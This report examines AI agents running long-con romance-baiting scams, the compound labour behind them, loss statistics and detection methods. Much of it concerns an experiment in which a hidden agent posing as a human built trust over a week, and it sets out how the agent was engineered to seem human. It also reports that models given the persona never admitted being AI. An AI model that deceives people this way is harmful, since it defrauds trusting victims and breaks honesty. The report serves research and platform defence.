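# Long-running social engineering by AI agents, and how platforms detect it

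## How long-running deceptions work and what an agent could take over

Social engineering is deceiving people into handing over money, access or information. Much of it is quick, such as a text about an unpaid road toll or a call from someone who claims to work for the victim's bank. In a long con, the deceiver spends days, weeks or months building trust before making the request that matters, and for most of that time writes nothing that an outsider would find suspicious. Romance scams are the best-known kind, but a deceiver can also pose as a colleague and befriend a company's staff to gain access to its systems, or join an online community under false pretences to gain influence over it.

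A long con used to need a person at the keyboard from start to finish, which limited how many victims one deceiver could handle. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write this sort of conversation. A model on its own only answers when prompted. An agent is a language model run in a program that gives it memory, tools and a schedule, so it can refer to something a person wrote last week or send a good-morning message without anyone telling it to. This raises the questions of how much of a long con an agent can run and where a platform could catch it. A platform here means the dating app, social network, forum or messenger where the deceiver meets or messages the target.

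Much of the evidence concerns romance-baiting, a scam in which the scammer builds a romantic or friendly bond with the target and then steers them into a fake investment. Many people call it pig-butchering, but some researchers avoid that name because it dehumanises victims.

### One scam from the first text to the last

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of these operations and five victims between 2022 and 2025. They divide the scam into three stages: Hook (contact), Line (trust-building) and Sinker (extraction). The messages described below are real messages that victims shared with the researchers, though they may not all come from one victim. The insiders' accounts describe the scammers' side.

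The contact stage can start with an apparent wrong-number text. "Nicole" asks whether this is Mary's number, then apologises at length when the recipient says it isn't, and the recipient reassures her. Operators send openers like this in bulk, or make contact through dating and social media profiles set up with purchased identities. In the first few chats, the operator has to find out the person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, rarely reply or keep doubting. It suggests that the others move to an encrypted messenger for privacy, where the original platform can't see the conversation.

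Trust-building then takes weeks or months. The scammer sends everyday messages, asking whether the victim slept well or reminding him to have lunch on time. In one exchange, the scammer asks about the victim's dream. The victim says he wants to raise a family with someone he loves, and she replies that she hopes he is "my Mr. Right". One trafficking survivor told interviewers about playing a successful woman in her 30s who worked in the beauty industry. The compound chose that industry because most men would not ask many questions about it, and because it made her look as if she didn't need their money. The scammer gradually brings up investing, as something the persona happens to be good at and could teach. If the victim insists on a video call, the operators can use face-swapping software or a stand-in.

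Once the victim trusts the persona, the worker must hand the conversation over to a senior operator. Nothing need change on the victim's screen.

The senior operator introduces a fake trading platform. One insider had heard that a copy of such a site, including its source code, sells for a little over $200. The victim puts in a small sum, sees a profit on the screen, and can often withdraw some real money. The operator then presses for larger deposits and gives the victim less time to think. In the victims' messages, one person has deposited 80,000 USDT (a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, so about $80,000) and cannot afford the last 40,000. When a victim tries to withdraw, the scammers use invented fees, a frozen account or a "system error" as a reason to ask for more money. The final message in the victims' sequence is "hello?". The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes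 the same ending, in which scammers demand taxes and fees at withdrawal as a last attempt to get money before they disappear.

Bank records also show the slow build-up. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, romance scam victims made an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025, the most of the eight scam types it tracks. The average payment works out at about £640. Investment scam victims made just under four payments per case, but lost more than twice as much overall. The romance scam figures are only loosely comparable to romance-baiting, because UK Finance's category describes the older version of the scam, in which the supposed partner needs money for a visa, an illness or a flight.

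### Who does the work in a scam compound

Criminal syndicates run romance-baiting from compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, some purpose-built and others in former casinos or apartment blocks. A compound provides offices, food and lodging, and may house several "online investment companies", each with its own divisions, formal training and an HR department.

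The researchers mapped one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that HR personnel had confirmed. About 260 of the staff (87%) worked on contact and trust-building. The other 40 or so (13%) handled extraction, strategy, money laundering and the technical infrastructure.

Many of the people in the larger group are there against their will. Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, and most of those were trafficking survivors. They described quotas, threats of violence if they missed them, and inflated charges that kept workers in debt, including a bill one person got for "breathing seaside air". The FBI also attributes these scams largely to organised groups that use trafficking victims as forced labour.

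The work is heavily scripted. A Malaysian survivor recalled copying and pasting from prepared dialogues and being trained in how to give the target "emotional value". Newcomers can start quickly because they can follow a playbook for keeping up the persona and answering objections. Gressel and colleagues consider 87% of the labour ready for automation, mainly because it is text-based, repetitive and already separated from the rest by the hand-over.

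That percentage comes from a single division and measures headcount rather than skill or revenue. A syndicate could replace all 260 of those people and still depend on the other 40. Across the full set of interviews, insiders said that extraction goes to senior specialists because it is short and decisive, and one mistake can waste weeks of grooming. The specialists have to improvise and sense when a victim is about to back out. Someone also has to run the fake platform and launder the proceeds.

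### Three degrees of automation

"AI-powered scam" can refer to anything from a scammer using a translation tool to a program that runs by itself for a month. This section uses three more specific terms. In an assisted scam, a person sends every message with AI help. In a semi-automated scam, a bot handles some messages and a person handles the rest. A stage of a scam is autonomous if an agent runs it without human involvement. The table shows what each term would mean in practice.

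| | Contact | Trust-building | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | A person sends openers that a model has translated or reworded | A person asks a model for a draft reply, then edits and sends it | A senior operator uses a model for language and tone |
| Semi-automated | A bot sends openers and sorts the answers; a person takes over the promising ones | A bot keeps up the daily small talk; a person steps in for doubts and video calls | A bot answers routine questions about the platform; a person asks for the money |
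| Autonomous | An agent opens, screens and moves the target to another messenger | An agent keeps up the persona for weeks, remembers details and writes first | An agent presents the investment, deals with resistance and presses for deposits |

The terms apply to one stage at a time. One operation could automate contact completely, give its workers drafting tools for trust-building and leave extraction to people. Insiders report that assisted work is already routine, and Gressel and colleagues tested an autonomous agent on the trust-building stage in a seven-day experiment. An agent that only chats does not replace the people who work outside the conversation, such as those who obtain identities and move money.

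Even when an agent is described as autonomous, a human normally sets the criminal goal. That person decides to run the scam, chooses the persona and the kind of target, and collects the money. The agent carries out instructions that may look harmless by themselves, such as to be a warm and attentive friend. An AI system that took up fraud for its own purposes would be a different problem, with different evidence.

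### How much people lose

Most official figures for the United States come from two agencies. The FBI runs an internet crime complaint centre, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, keeps a database of fraud reports, which it summarised for Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). In Britain, banks report through UK Finance and victims report to a national service. The City of London Police, the lead force for fraud, published that service's totals in *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* and *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*.

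| Source | Category, 2025 | Reports or cases | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Cryptocurrency investment fraud | 61,559 | $7.2 billion |
| FBI | Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million |
| FTC | Investment scams | – | $7.9 billion |
| FTC | Romance scams | – | $1.48 billion |
| City of London Police | Investment fraud | 34,673 | £879.8 million |
| City of London Police | Romance fraud | 10,784 | £102 million |
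| UK Finance | Investment scams | 14,893 | £221.5 million |
| UK Finance | Romance scams | 6,335 | £39.2 million |

The FTC's consumer alert (2026) gives total romance scam losses as "$1.48 million", which must be a slip for billion, since Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* reports more than $1.16 billion from the agency's own data for the first nine months of 2025 alone. The alert also puts the loss at $2,020 per person. That is probably a median, because the nine-month total averages about $21,000 across its 55,604 complaints, with a few very large losses making up much of the money.

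Adding these rows together would count some cases more than once, because the FTC's database includes the FBI's reports and a British victim may well have told both the bank and the police. Romance-baiting has no row of its own, and a case can be recorded under investment or romance depending on who fills in the form. The closest match is the FBI's cryptocurrency category, since the agency describes long-term scams that can start with a text or on a dating app and end on a fake trading platform. But that category also covers investment groups that involve no fake romance.

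British losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into making the transfer, rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, as Business Quarter reported in *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Lloyds Banking Group counted 24% more romance scam reports in the year to August 2026 than in the year before, while the average loss fell by a fifth to £4,078, according to Hits Radio's *Surge in reports of romance scams among Gen Z*. If AI made it easier to reach potential victims, we would expect roughly this pattern, with more victims each losing less. But the lower average may instead reflect a change in who gets scammed, because reports grew fastest among 18-to-24-year-olds and younger victims typically lose less.

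These numbers are all too low. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. Consumers reported a little over $12 billion in fraud losses for 2024, but the FTC estimates that actual losses could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

None of the figures separates scams run by agents from scams run by people. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Romance fraud accounts for $19 million of that, about 2% of all romance losses, and investment fraud for $632 million, about 7% of all investment losses. In Britain, the City of London Police recorded 956 reports in 2025-26 in which the victim named AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. These counts depend on what victims noticed, so they include clumsy celebrity deepfakes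 but mostly miss well-written text conversations. The FBI takes the gap between the AI figure and total investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may have been involved.

### How to judge a detector

Anyone who claims to detect these scams has to report three numbers. Recall is the share of scams that the detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are scams. People often confuse the last two, but when scams are rare, a detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision.

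Suppose a platform scans 1,000,000 conversations and 1 in 1,000 is a scam (an illustrative rate). A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 900 of the 1,000 scams, but it would also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent conversations. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags would be right, a precision of about 8%. If the platform suspended every flagged account, it would suspend about 11 innocent users for each scammer.

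In general, where *b* is the share of conversations that are scams:

precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*))

With *b* this small, better recall hardly raises precision. A detector that caught all 1,000 scams at the same false-positive rate would have only 9% precision. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while keeping recall at 90% would raise precision to about 47%. Checking only a group of accounts in which scams are more common has a similar effect. At 1 scam in 100, the original detector would reach about 48% precision.

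The precision a platform needs depends on what it does with a flag. A message reminding a user not to send money to people they have never met barely inconveniences an innocent pair, so a precision of 8% may be acceptable there, but it would not be for a ban or a frozen payment. Timing also matters in a long con, and recall measured over whole conversations counts a flag on the third day the same as one raised after the victim has transferred the savings.

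## The main views on automation and on detection

Most people who study these scams agree that scammers use AI. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone or draft replies. Researchers disagree about whether crews will keep using AI this way or hand weeks of conversation to an agent, and about where a platform should look for the deception. The two disputes are connected because a detector that looks for signs of a machine is no use against a scam that people still type by hand.

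### Agents will take over trust-building

Gressel and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, giving four incentives for a syndicate to automate. First, a model could do the repetitive text work for less money. Second, it can keep up many conversations at once, in several languages, and adapt to each victim's mood. Third, agents would make a syndicate more resilient, because there would be no building full of chat workers for police to raid. Fourth, agents may be better at the job. In the researchers' seven-day experiment, 46% of participants did what the agent asked, compared with 18% for the human partners.

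The researchers expect some of these incentives to get stronger. Models are getting cheaper to use, while police pressure on the compounds makes coerced labour harder to rely on. Some syndicates already employ AI specialists, and a minority of insiders described pilots in which one worker uses a model to answer several victims at once. The researchers expect other syndicates to copy the first one that raises its profits this way.

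They write of the "inevitability of full automation", but they also expect people to keep doing the final extraction. Their firmer claim is that agents will take over contact and trust-building.

Lesley Land, who researches romance and investment scams at UNSW Business School in Australia, goes further and says agents could handle extraction. Older romance scams needed constant human input, Land told Donaldson (2026) in *Valentine's Day is coming*, but agents could plan and act independently, maintain a fake relationship and eventually persuade the victim to part with money. Land is describing what the technology could do and gives no example of an agent that has done all of it.

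*Your Token Is Gone* (2026) similarly describes scams turning into automated pipelines that imitate a persona, look up information about the victim and continue a conversation across channels. It proposes making scammers' agents waste paid computing time. Most of its evidence comes from research on legitimate agents and on phishing, which shows that the parts exist but not that scammers have put them together.

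The cost argument has also grown stronger since the insiders spoke. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, estimate that agents running on mid-sized open-weight models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90%. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer seeing the traffic.

### AI stays a tool for human crews

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for signs that AI was changing cybercrime. They treat criminals as small start-ups, and argue that these struggle to grow because of "boring" work such as administration, dealing with customers and cashing out. Police and technology companies try to make this work harder. Criminals also have no investors to pay for failed experiments, and an old script that works may cost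 less than a new AI system. For these reasons, they consider laboratory demonstrations a poor guide to what criminals will adopt.

Up to January 2026, the researchers found almost no discussion on the forums of using agents to run the logistics of cybercrime, and nobody selling such a service. They argue that if it worked, guides and services would have appeared there by then. Some discussion of agents followed later in 2026, mostly about administrative chores and bots. The researchers advise governments and industry not to panic.

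The forum posts also cast doubt on the benefits of scale. Some users say that chatbots have made potential victims more suspicious, which has made contact with a real person more valuable. Others say they are losing victims to companion chatbots, which lonely people now use openly. If these users are right, each new bot makes the others slightly less profitable.

But this evidence has a large gap on romance-baiting. Hughes and colleagues deliberately studied underground forums that anyone can join, rather than serious organised crime, and a syndicate with its own software team has little reason to ask for help there. Hughes and colleagues also list some forms of romance scam among the few areas where AI has already had a real effect.

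Cheap labour is another reason to expect scam operations to keep using people. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether AI models will run a small marketplace scam, points out that an agent uses up tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, in every conversation, including those that earn nothing. The scam is therefore profitable only if tokens are very cheap, most of the people the agent talks to end up paying, or the few who pay lose a lot. Romance-baiting seems to meet the last condition, since victims often lose tens of thousands of dollars.

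Moving the stolen money is another bottleneck. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), which studies AI agents that pose as victims to draw information out of scammers, stolen funds commonly pass through mule accounts, bank accounts whose owners may not know that they are helping a criminal. Scammers screen the people they talk to partly to avoid exposing this "fragile infrastructure". An agent that reached ten times as many victims would need more accounts and would risk exposing them to more decoys. But scammers recruit mules through fake job offers and romance scams, so an agent might ease part of this bottleneck by taking over those conversations.

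Among model providers, the companies whose models agents run on, OpenAI comes closest to this view. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes criminals who combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. OpenAI judges that how a scam reaches its targets matters a great deal, however much AI the scammers use. In a case it calls "Date Bait", a Cambodian network bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted those who clicked, and a mix of human operators and automation continued the chat on Telegram. A "mentor" who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages then pressed the targets for larger and larger payments. The scam was semi-automated, with a division of labour much like the one in the compounds. In *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes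 OpenAI's account of another Cambodian network, whose operators used dating personas to build trust before they brought up cryptocurrency and gold trading.

OpenAI only sees criminals who use its own models, however, so its cases can't show what others do with open-weight ones.

A case from another provider only partly fits either view. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps that used its Claude models. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), a Chinese article about the report, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Staff could step in when a user asked for a video call. AI kept up the relationships, as Gressel and colleagues would predict, and people were still needed, but to prove that a real person was there rather than to extract the money. Users paid by buying virtual coins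 in the app, so nobody had to talk them into one huge deposit. Operators can apparently avoid the need for skilled extraction by charging in a different way. Anthropic says it picked its cases because they were notable and novel, so this one is weak evidence of how common such operations are.

### Read the conversation as it develops

Filters that check one message at a time are badly suited to detecting a long con, because each message can be friendly on its own. Gressel and colleagues propose analysing how a whole conversation develops instead, looking for patterns such as intimacy that grows unusually fast and then turns into talk of money. This is one kind of linguistic drift, a measurable change over time in how an account writes or where it steers the conversation.

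This approach is attractive because a scammer can't remove every sign it relies on. A model can easily reword every message, and a patient scammer can slow the romance down, but someone eventually has to bring up the investment. By then, the victim may already be deeply attached.

Encryption is a bigger obstacle. Once a target has moved to another messenger, the dating app's operator can no longer see the conversation. If the messenger uses end-to-end encryption, its operator can't read the chat either, because only the users' devices can decrypt it. A detector could still run on the user's phone. A model provider can also read what an agent writes if it hosts the agent's model. But if a person takes over for the extraction, the provider may see only friendly conversation, as Gressel and colleagues point out.

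Detection also intrudes on privacy, because a platform would have to analyse the intimate messages of all its users to find a few criminals. Honest couples get close quickly and eventually talk about money, just as scammers and their victims do.

### Watch the accounts instead of the words

If a model can endlessly reword the same message, a platform might do better to look at what is sending it. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams that people had posted about on Reddit, found that more than 95% resembled other scams in meaning but not in sentence structure. Romance and wrong-number scams had no clear subtypes that followed a fixed template. The study concludes that AI-written text makes text-based defences less effective. This is a strong argument against filters that match particular wording, but a weaker one against detectors that compare meaning,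 because the messages have similar meanings.

OpenAI supports a milder version of this view. In one influence operation, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, so the difference can't have come from the text. The company recommends studying who the deceivers are and how they behave, as well as what they write.

Network signals are evidence from what accounts share, such as devices, payment addresses, timing or contacts. The argument for using them is that operators save money by reusing what they have. New wording is nearly free, but a thousand accounts need identities, phone numbers, devices and somewhere to receive money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identity documents for a fake profile cost $70 to $100. A messenger can collect many of these signals even when it can't read the messages. This is less intrusive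 than reading them, but a record of who talks to whom is also sensitive, and people who share a phone or an internet connection can look like a criminal network.

AI may be making this kind of evidence easier to fake too. Hughes and colleagues found good evidence that forum users adopt AI to disguise their bots as people. Since January 2026, they have also seen more discussion of phone farms, collections of real handsets used to get around limits on how many accounts one device can run. The security company Human Security warns that AI is making it much easier to set up such farms for scams (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*).

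### Verify people and slow payments

SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026) argues that platforms should check identities rather than rely on people to spot fakes. It draws on an economics paper by Xieyu Yin and Fenghua Wen, which states that "Trust can attract fraud when it delays verification." Their model is about markets in general rather than dating, but it applies well to a long con, because people put off checking someone they trust, and weeks of affectionate messages give them more and more reason to wait. An identity check by the platform doesn't depend on the victim becoming suspicious.

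The argument for slowing payments is similar. *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) describes a woman who waited for an online boyfriend to fly in, although part of her knew he wouldn't come. The scam lasted eight months and cost her $90,000 (Linderman, *I want to cry, I want to vomit*, 2026). She already suspected he was fake, so a warning would have added little. Delaying a payment gives a bank or a relative time to step in, although a determined victim can wait out the delay.

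Both measures can be used even when private messages are encrypted, because neither requires anyone to read them. But every user has to prove who they are, including those with good reasons to use another name, and some legitimate payments arrive late.

Scammers can get past identity checks by buying documents or using face-swapping software. A real person can also appear on camera for an AI persona, as in the dating-app case. Gressel and colleagues suggest that users ask their partner to do a task that people do better than language models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. Those puzzles would need replacing as models improve, and a trafficked worker would pass them anyway. A platform's checks are useless if the platform is dishonest, and KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that some apps are themselves part of the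 scam. Payment delays could still help in those cases, but they do nothing against a deceiver who wants access to a company's systems or influence over a community.

### The questions that divide them

- Does trust in an agent last for weeks? Gressel and colleagues tested it for seven days, but they argue that an agent only has to build enough trust for a senior operator to take over. If agents start to give themselves away in the third or fourth week, crews will still need people in the chat.
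- Are agents cheaper than people? The insiders thought not, while *Cheap Date?* estimates a large saving. The answer depends on which models the scammers can use, and on how much of the total cost is conversation rather than advertising, accounts and laundering.
- Do autonomous cases exist? Gressel and colleagues had heard of no operation that had completely automated trust-building, and the dating-app network kept staff ready for video calls. There may be no fully autonomous scams yet, or they may run on open-weight models where no provider can see them.
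- Which signals survive automation? A detector trained on the scripts that compound workers copy and paste could fail once agents write the messages, and one that looks for machine-like behaviour would miss human crews. Requests for money and the accounts that receive it should be harder to disguise, but they may appear too late to protect the victim.

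## Can an agent hold a stranger's trust?

Gressel and colleagues had volunteers chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners they believed were people, though one was an agent. As far as the researchers know, nobody had tested a hidden AI for that long before.

### The seven-day experiment

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and related networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 enrolled in the main study. Ten of those 32 withdrew, leaving 22 people to analyse. They were 14 women and eight men from 12 countries, and most had a university degree.

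Participants thought the study was about how people form relationships online. They had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, using only text. The human partners came from the same university, chatted as part of their jobs and had received six hours of training. Both the human partners and the agent followed seven-day plans that the researchers had based on scam playbooks and victims' chats. Each participant got partners of the opposite gender, but the conversations had to stay platonic.

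On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment app used in a real scam. The compliance rate is the share of participants who do what a partner asks. Participants then rated how much they trusted each partner before learning that one of them was an AI. An ethics board approved the deception, and staff reviewed the chats twice a day for signs of distress.

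### What the agent needed beyond a chatbot

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages. GPT-4o summarised the chats and took over during outages. Both models are now several generations old. A plain chatbot connected to WhatsApp would have given itself away, so the researchers built a program around the models to deal with four problems.

The first was memory. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next and only has the text that the program sends it. So each morning, the program put together a new starting text with the persona's life story, a summary of every earlier day and the most recent messages.

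The agent also followed a daily agenda, without which a week of chatting might never have led to a request. The agenda moved the conversation from small talk to more personal subjects. On day four, the persona was ill and in a reflective mood, which invited sympathy. On day five, it mentioned helping a friend improve an app, and two days later it asked the participant to try that app.

Another sign of a chatbot is that it replies at once, at any hour, in long, tidy paragraphs. That may pass unnoticed in one short exchange, but over a week it looks odd. So the program delayed the replies, made them look like casual texting and kept the agent offline overnight.

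Finally, the agent sometimes had to write first, because a friend who never does soon seems uninterested. After a long silence, the program used a separate model to judge whether the participant seemed open to more conversation or had already said goodnight. If a message seemed appropriate, the agent sent a light one to restart the conversation.

The agent forgot one participant's name and introduced itself a second time. It apologised for being forgetful, and participants readily accepted the apology.

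### Participants trusted the agent more

The questionnaire used three established scales, with answers from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each participant's ratings of the two partners. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the partners did not actually differ.

| Measure | Example of what participants rated | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
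| Emotional trust | Whether the partner would want to listen | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Whether talking to the partner made them less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust in online conversation | Whether they felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | The scales combined | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The agent scored higher on every measure. With five tests, one p-value could easily fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. A strict correction lowers the threshold to 0.01, which the results for emotional trust and overall trust still meet.

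The paper labels the effect sizes *r*, the usual symbol for a correlation, but they are almost certainly Cohen's *d*, which is the average difference divided by how much the differences vary between people. With 22 participants, a p-value of 0.007 corresponds to a test statistic of about 2.99, which gives a *d* of 2.99 / √22, or 0.64. The label matters because a correlation of 0.64 would be very large, while a *d* of 0.64 is between medium and large by convention. With so few people, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.1.

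The agent's advantage was clearest in making participants feel listened to. One participant called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". The advantage was weaker for reliability, which seems closer to the kind of trust someone would need before handing over their savings.

Participants also wrote much more to the agent, sending it between 70% and 80% of their messages, according to Gressel and colleagues. The paper describes this as nearly twice as many as the human partner got, but those percentages work out to between two and four times as many. Some of the difference may be because participants liked the agent, and some because of its design. The agent sent several short messages where a person might send one, and it restarted conversations that had gone quiet, so participants had more to answer.

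### How firm is 46% against 18%?

With 22 participants, compliance rates of 46% and 18% mean that about 10 people installed the agent's app and about four installed the human's. Each rate on its own is a very rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 65% for the agent and about 7% to 39% for the human.

In the final version, published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Gressel and colleagues call the agent's compliance rate "significantly higher". They report no statistical test of the difference in either that version or their December 2025 preprint.

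Each participant received both requests, so the right test would be a paired one. It would count only the people who installed exactly one of the two apps, because installing both or neither doesn't show which partner was more persuasive. If the partners were equally persuasive, each person counted would be equally likely to have installed either app. The paper doesn't give the number who installed both, so there are five possibilities.

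| Installed both apps | Only the agent's | Only the human's | Exact p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

In the top row, six people installed only one app, and all six chose the agent's. The chance of six coins all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. The result passes the usual threshold only in this case. If installing one app had nothing to do with installing the other, we would expect about two people to have installed both, and the p-value would be about 0.11. The overlap may well have been larger, because some people are generally more willing to do favours.

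The compliance result is suggestive but weaker than the trust result. It still shows that an agent could get a sizeable minority of these participants to install something after a week, which is worrying even if the human partners would have done equally well with more practice.

### What else could explain the gap

The agent recommended a productivity app and the human partner recommended a puzzle app, each with a different pretext. The agent's persona claimed to have worked on its app, so trying it was a personal favour to a new friend. Trying a puzzle game may have been a less appealing request. This explanation would be easy to rule out if both partners had asked for the same app for the same reason, or if the researchers had swapped the apps for half of the participants.

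The human partners were also beginners. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice and the desperation of forced labour, and describe their performance as a conservative estimate of what a syndicate could do. That is reasonable for judging how dangerous scammers are, but the partners' inexperience weakens the claim that agents are better than scammers, since a more skilled human might have closed the gap. The paper also doesn't give the number of human partners. If there were only a few, one dull conversationalist paired with several participants could have lowered the human average.

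Talking to both partners in the same week may also have exaggerated the difference, because a person who answers between other tasks can seem distant next to a partner who is always attentive. Most scam victims don't have this direct comparison.

Another problem is that participants had to keep chatting. In a real scam, many targets stop replying in the first few days, and the study can't show how many of them an agent would keep. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but note that participants often chatted for longer than required. Unlike people who get an unexpected text from a stranger, participants also knew they were in a university study. This gave them good reason to think that a partner was safe, and perhaps that trying an app was part of being helpful.

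The ten withdrawals raise a similar issue. The paper attributes them to "non-study reasons" in one place and to time commitment or interest in another. Loss of interest would be very relevant, because scammers also lose targets who get bored. If we count everyone who withdrew as having refused, compliance falls to about 31% for the agent and 13% for the humans. The paired p-values stay the same, because someone who refused both requests doesn't favour either partner.

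The researchers argue, however, that their sample makes the agent look less dangerous than it is. University participants probably know more about technology than typical victims, and scammers pick out people who are lonely and responsive. This is plausible, but compulsory chatting and a trusted setting would make the agent look more dangerous, and we can't tell which effect is stronger. Installing a free app from an official store takes only a minute or two, and the researchers themselves say that the 46% doesn't predict how many people would lose money.

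### Recognising the AI afterwards

After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. During the week, some had briefly wondered whether the partner was an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One participant asked the partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

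Gressel and colleagues attribute participants' later success to hindsight bias, the feeling of having known something all along. That can explain why participants reinterpreted odd moments, but not why they were right. Random guessing would produce 20 or more correct answers out of 22 less than once in 16,000 tries. The agent must have left clues that participants could use once they had a reason to look.

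However, the message that revealed the deception may have given participants a hint. It described "an AI designed to build trust", and they saw it before they made their choice. Anyone who had found one partner unusually warm could have guessed from that description alone that this partner was the AI.

Asking the agent directly didn't reveal that it was an AI. In a separate test, the researchers gave the persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked each model five questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times apiece. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 answers.

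In shorter tests, people do badly even when they know they are looking for a machine. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with hidden partners and tries to tell the human from the computer. *Who are you?* (2026) reviews tests by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it had a persona to play. The older GPT-4 passed as human in at most 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. Both models' results depended heavily on their instructions.

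A less widely spoken language offers little protection. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that judges would beat chance in 36 games played in Finnish, but they were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The sample is small, so the judges' true accuracy when they made a choice could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, but they clearly had no easy way to spot the model. The result is relevant to romance-baiting crews, which work in many languages.

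These results seem hard to reconcile with 20 correct answers out of 22. The difference could come from the hint, the older model or the amount of material, since a week of chatting gives a person much more to look back on than a single game. If the amount of material explains the difference, a long con gives the target more evidence against the agent over time. But the target still has to look for it, and in both the Turing tests and the reveal, people were told that there was an AI to find. Even suspicion may not be enough, as the woman in Linderman's reporting found.

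### Staying in character for longer

Gressel and colleagues tested agents for a week, but a scam like this can take months. They say they couldn't test whether an agent would keep up a consistent persona for longer. Even if the agent only has to do so until a senior operator takes over, as they argue, that can take weeks.

The main technical worry is persona drift, in which a model gradually stops playing its assigned character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which drift began within as few as eight rounds of conversation. This may happen because the original instructions have less influence as the conversation gets longer. In one of those experiments, models stopped following the user's rules and eventually returned to their default way of answering, which would make an agent posing as a girlfriend start to sound like a customer service assistant.

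The WhatsApp agent stayed convincing enough well past eight rounds. Rebuilding its instructions every morning probably helped, because it kept the persona's story from getting lost in a week of messages.

Some evidence suggests that summaries alone don't solve the problem. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in 23 leading models from ten organisations during long programming sessions. Long sessions are regularly compacted, meaning a summary replaces the older part of the record. In one representative session of more than 9,000 steps, the researchers checked four Anthropic models after each of the first five compactions. Drift increased about as often as it decreased. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. A short exchange inserted into the session moved all the models back towards their usual assistant style.

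That study measured how well a model remains a helpful assistant while programming, which is very different from pretending to be someone's friend. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes conversations closer to those in a romance scam. It tracked the model's internal activity in several areas, using 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each. The model stayed close to its assistant character in programming and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations, where the simulated user was working through emotional problems.

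It partly helps a scammer when a model leaves its default character, since the agent isn't supposed to sound like an assistant. But the model won't necessarily settle into the character the scammer has chosen. Its behaviour could be hardest to predict during weeks of conversation about loneliness and past relationships.

Operators could also train the persona into the model instead of describing it in instructions. *Point of Order* (2025) did this with simulated participants in civic meetings. Over long simulations, personas that relied on instructions drifted more than the trained ones, and less predictably. Some trained personas became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, because they had more dialogue to work from. Anyone with the necessary skills and hardware can train an open-weight model this way.

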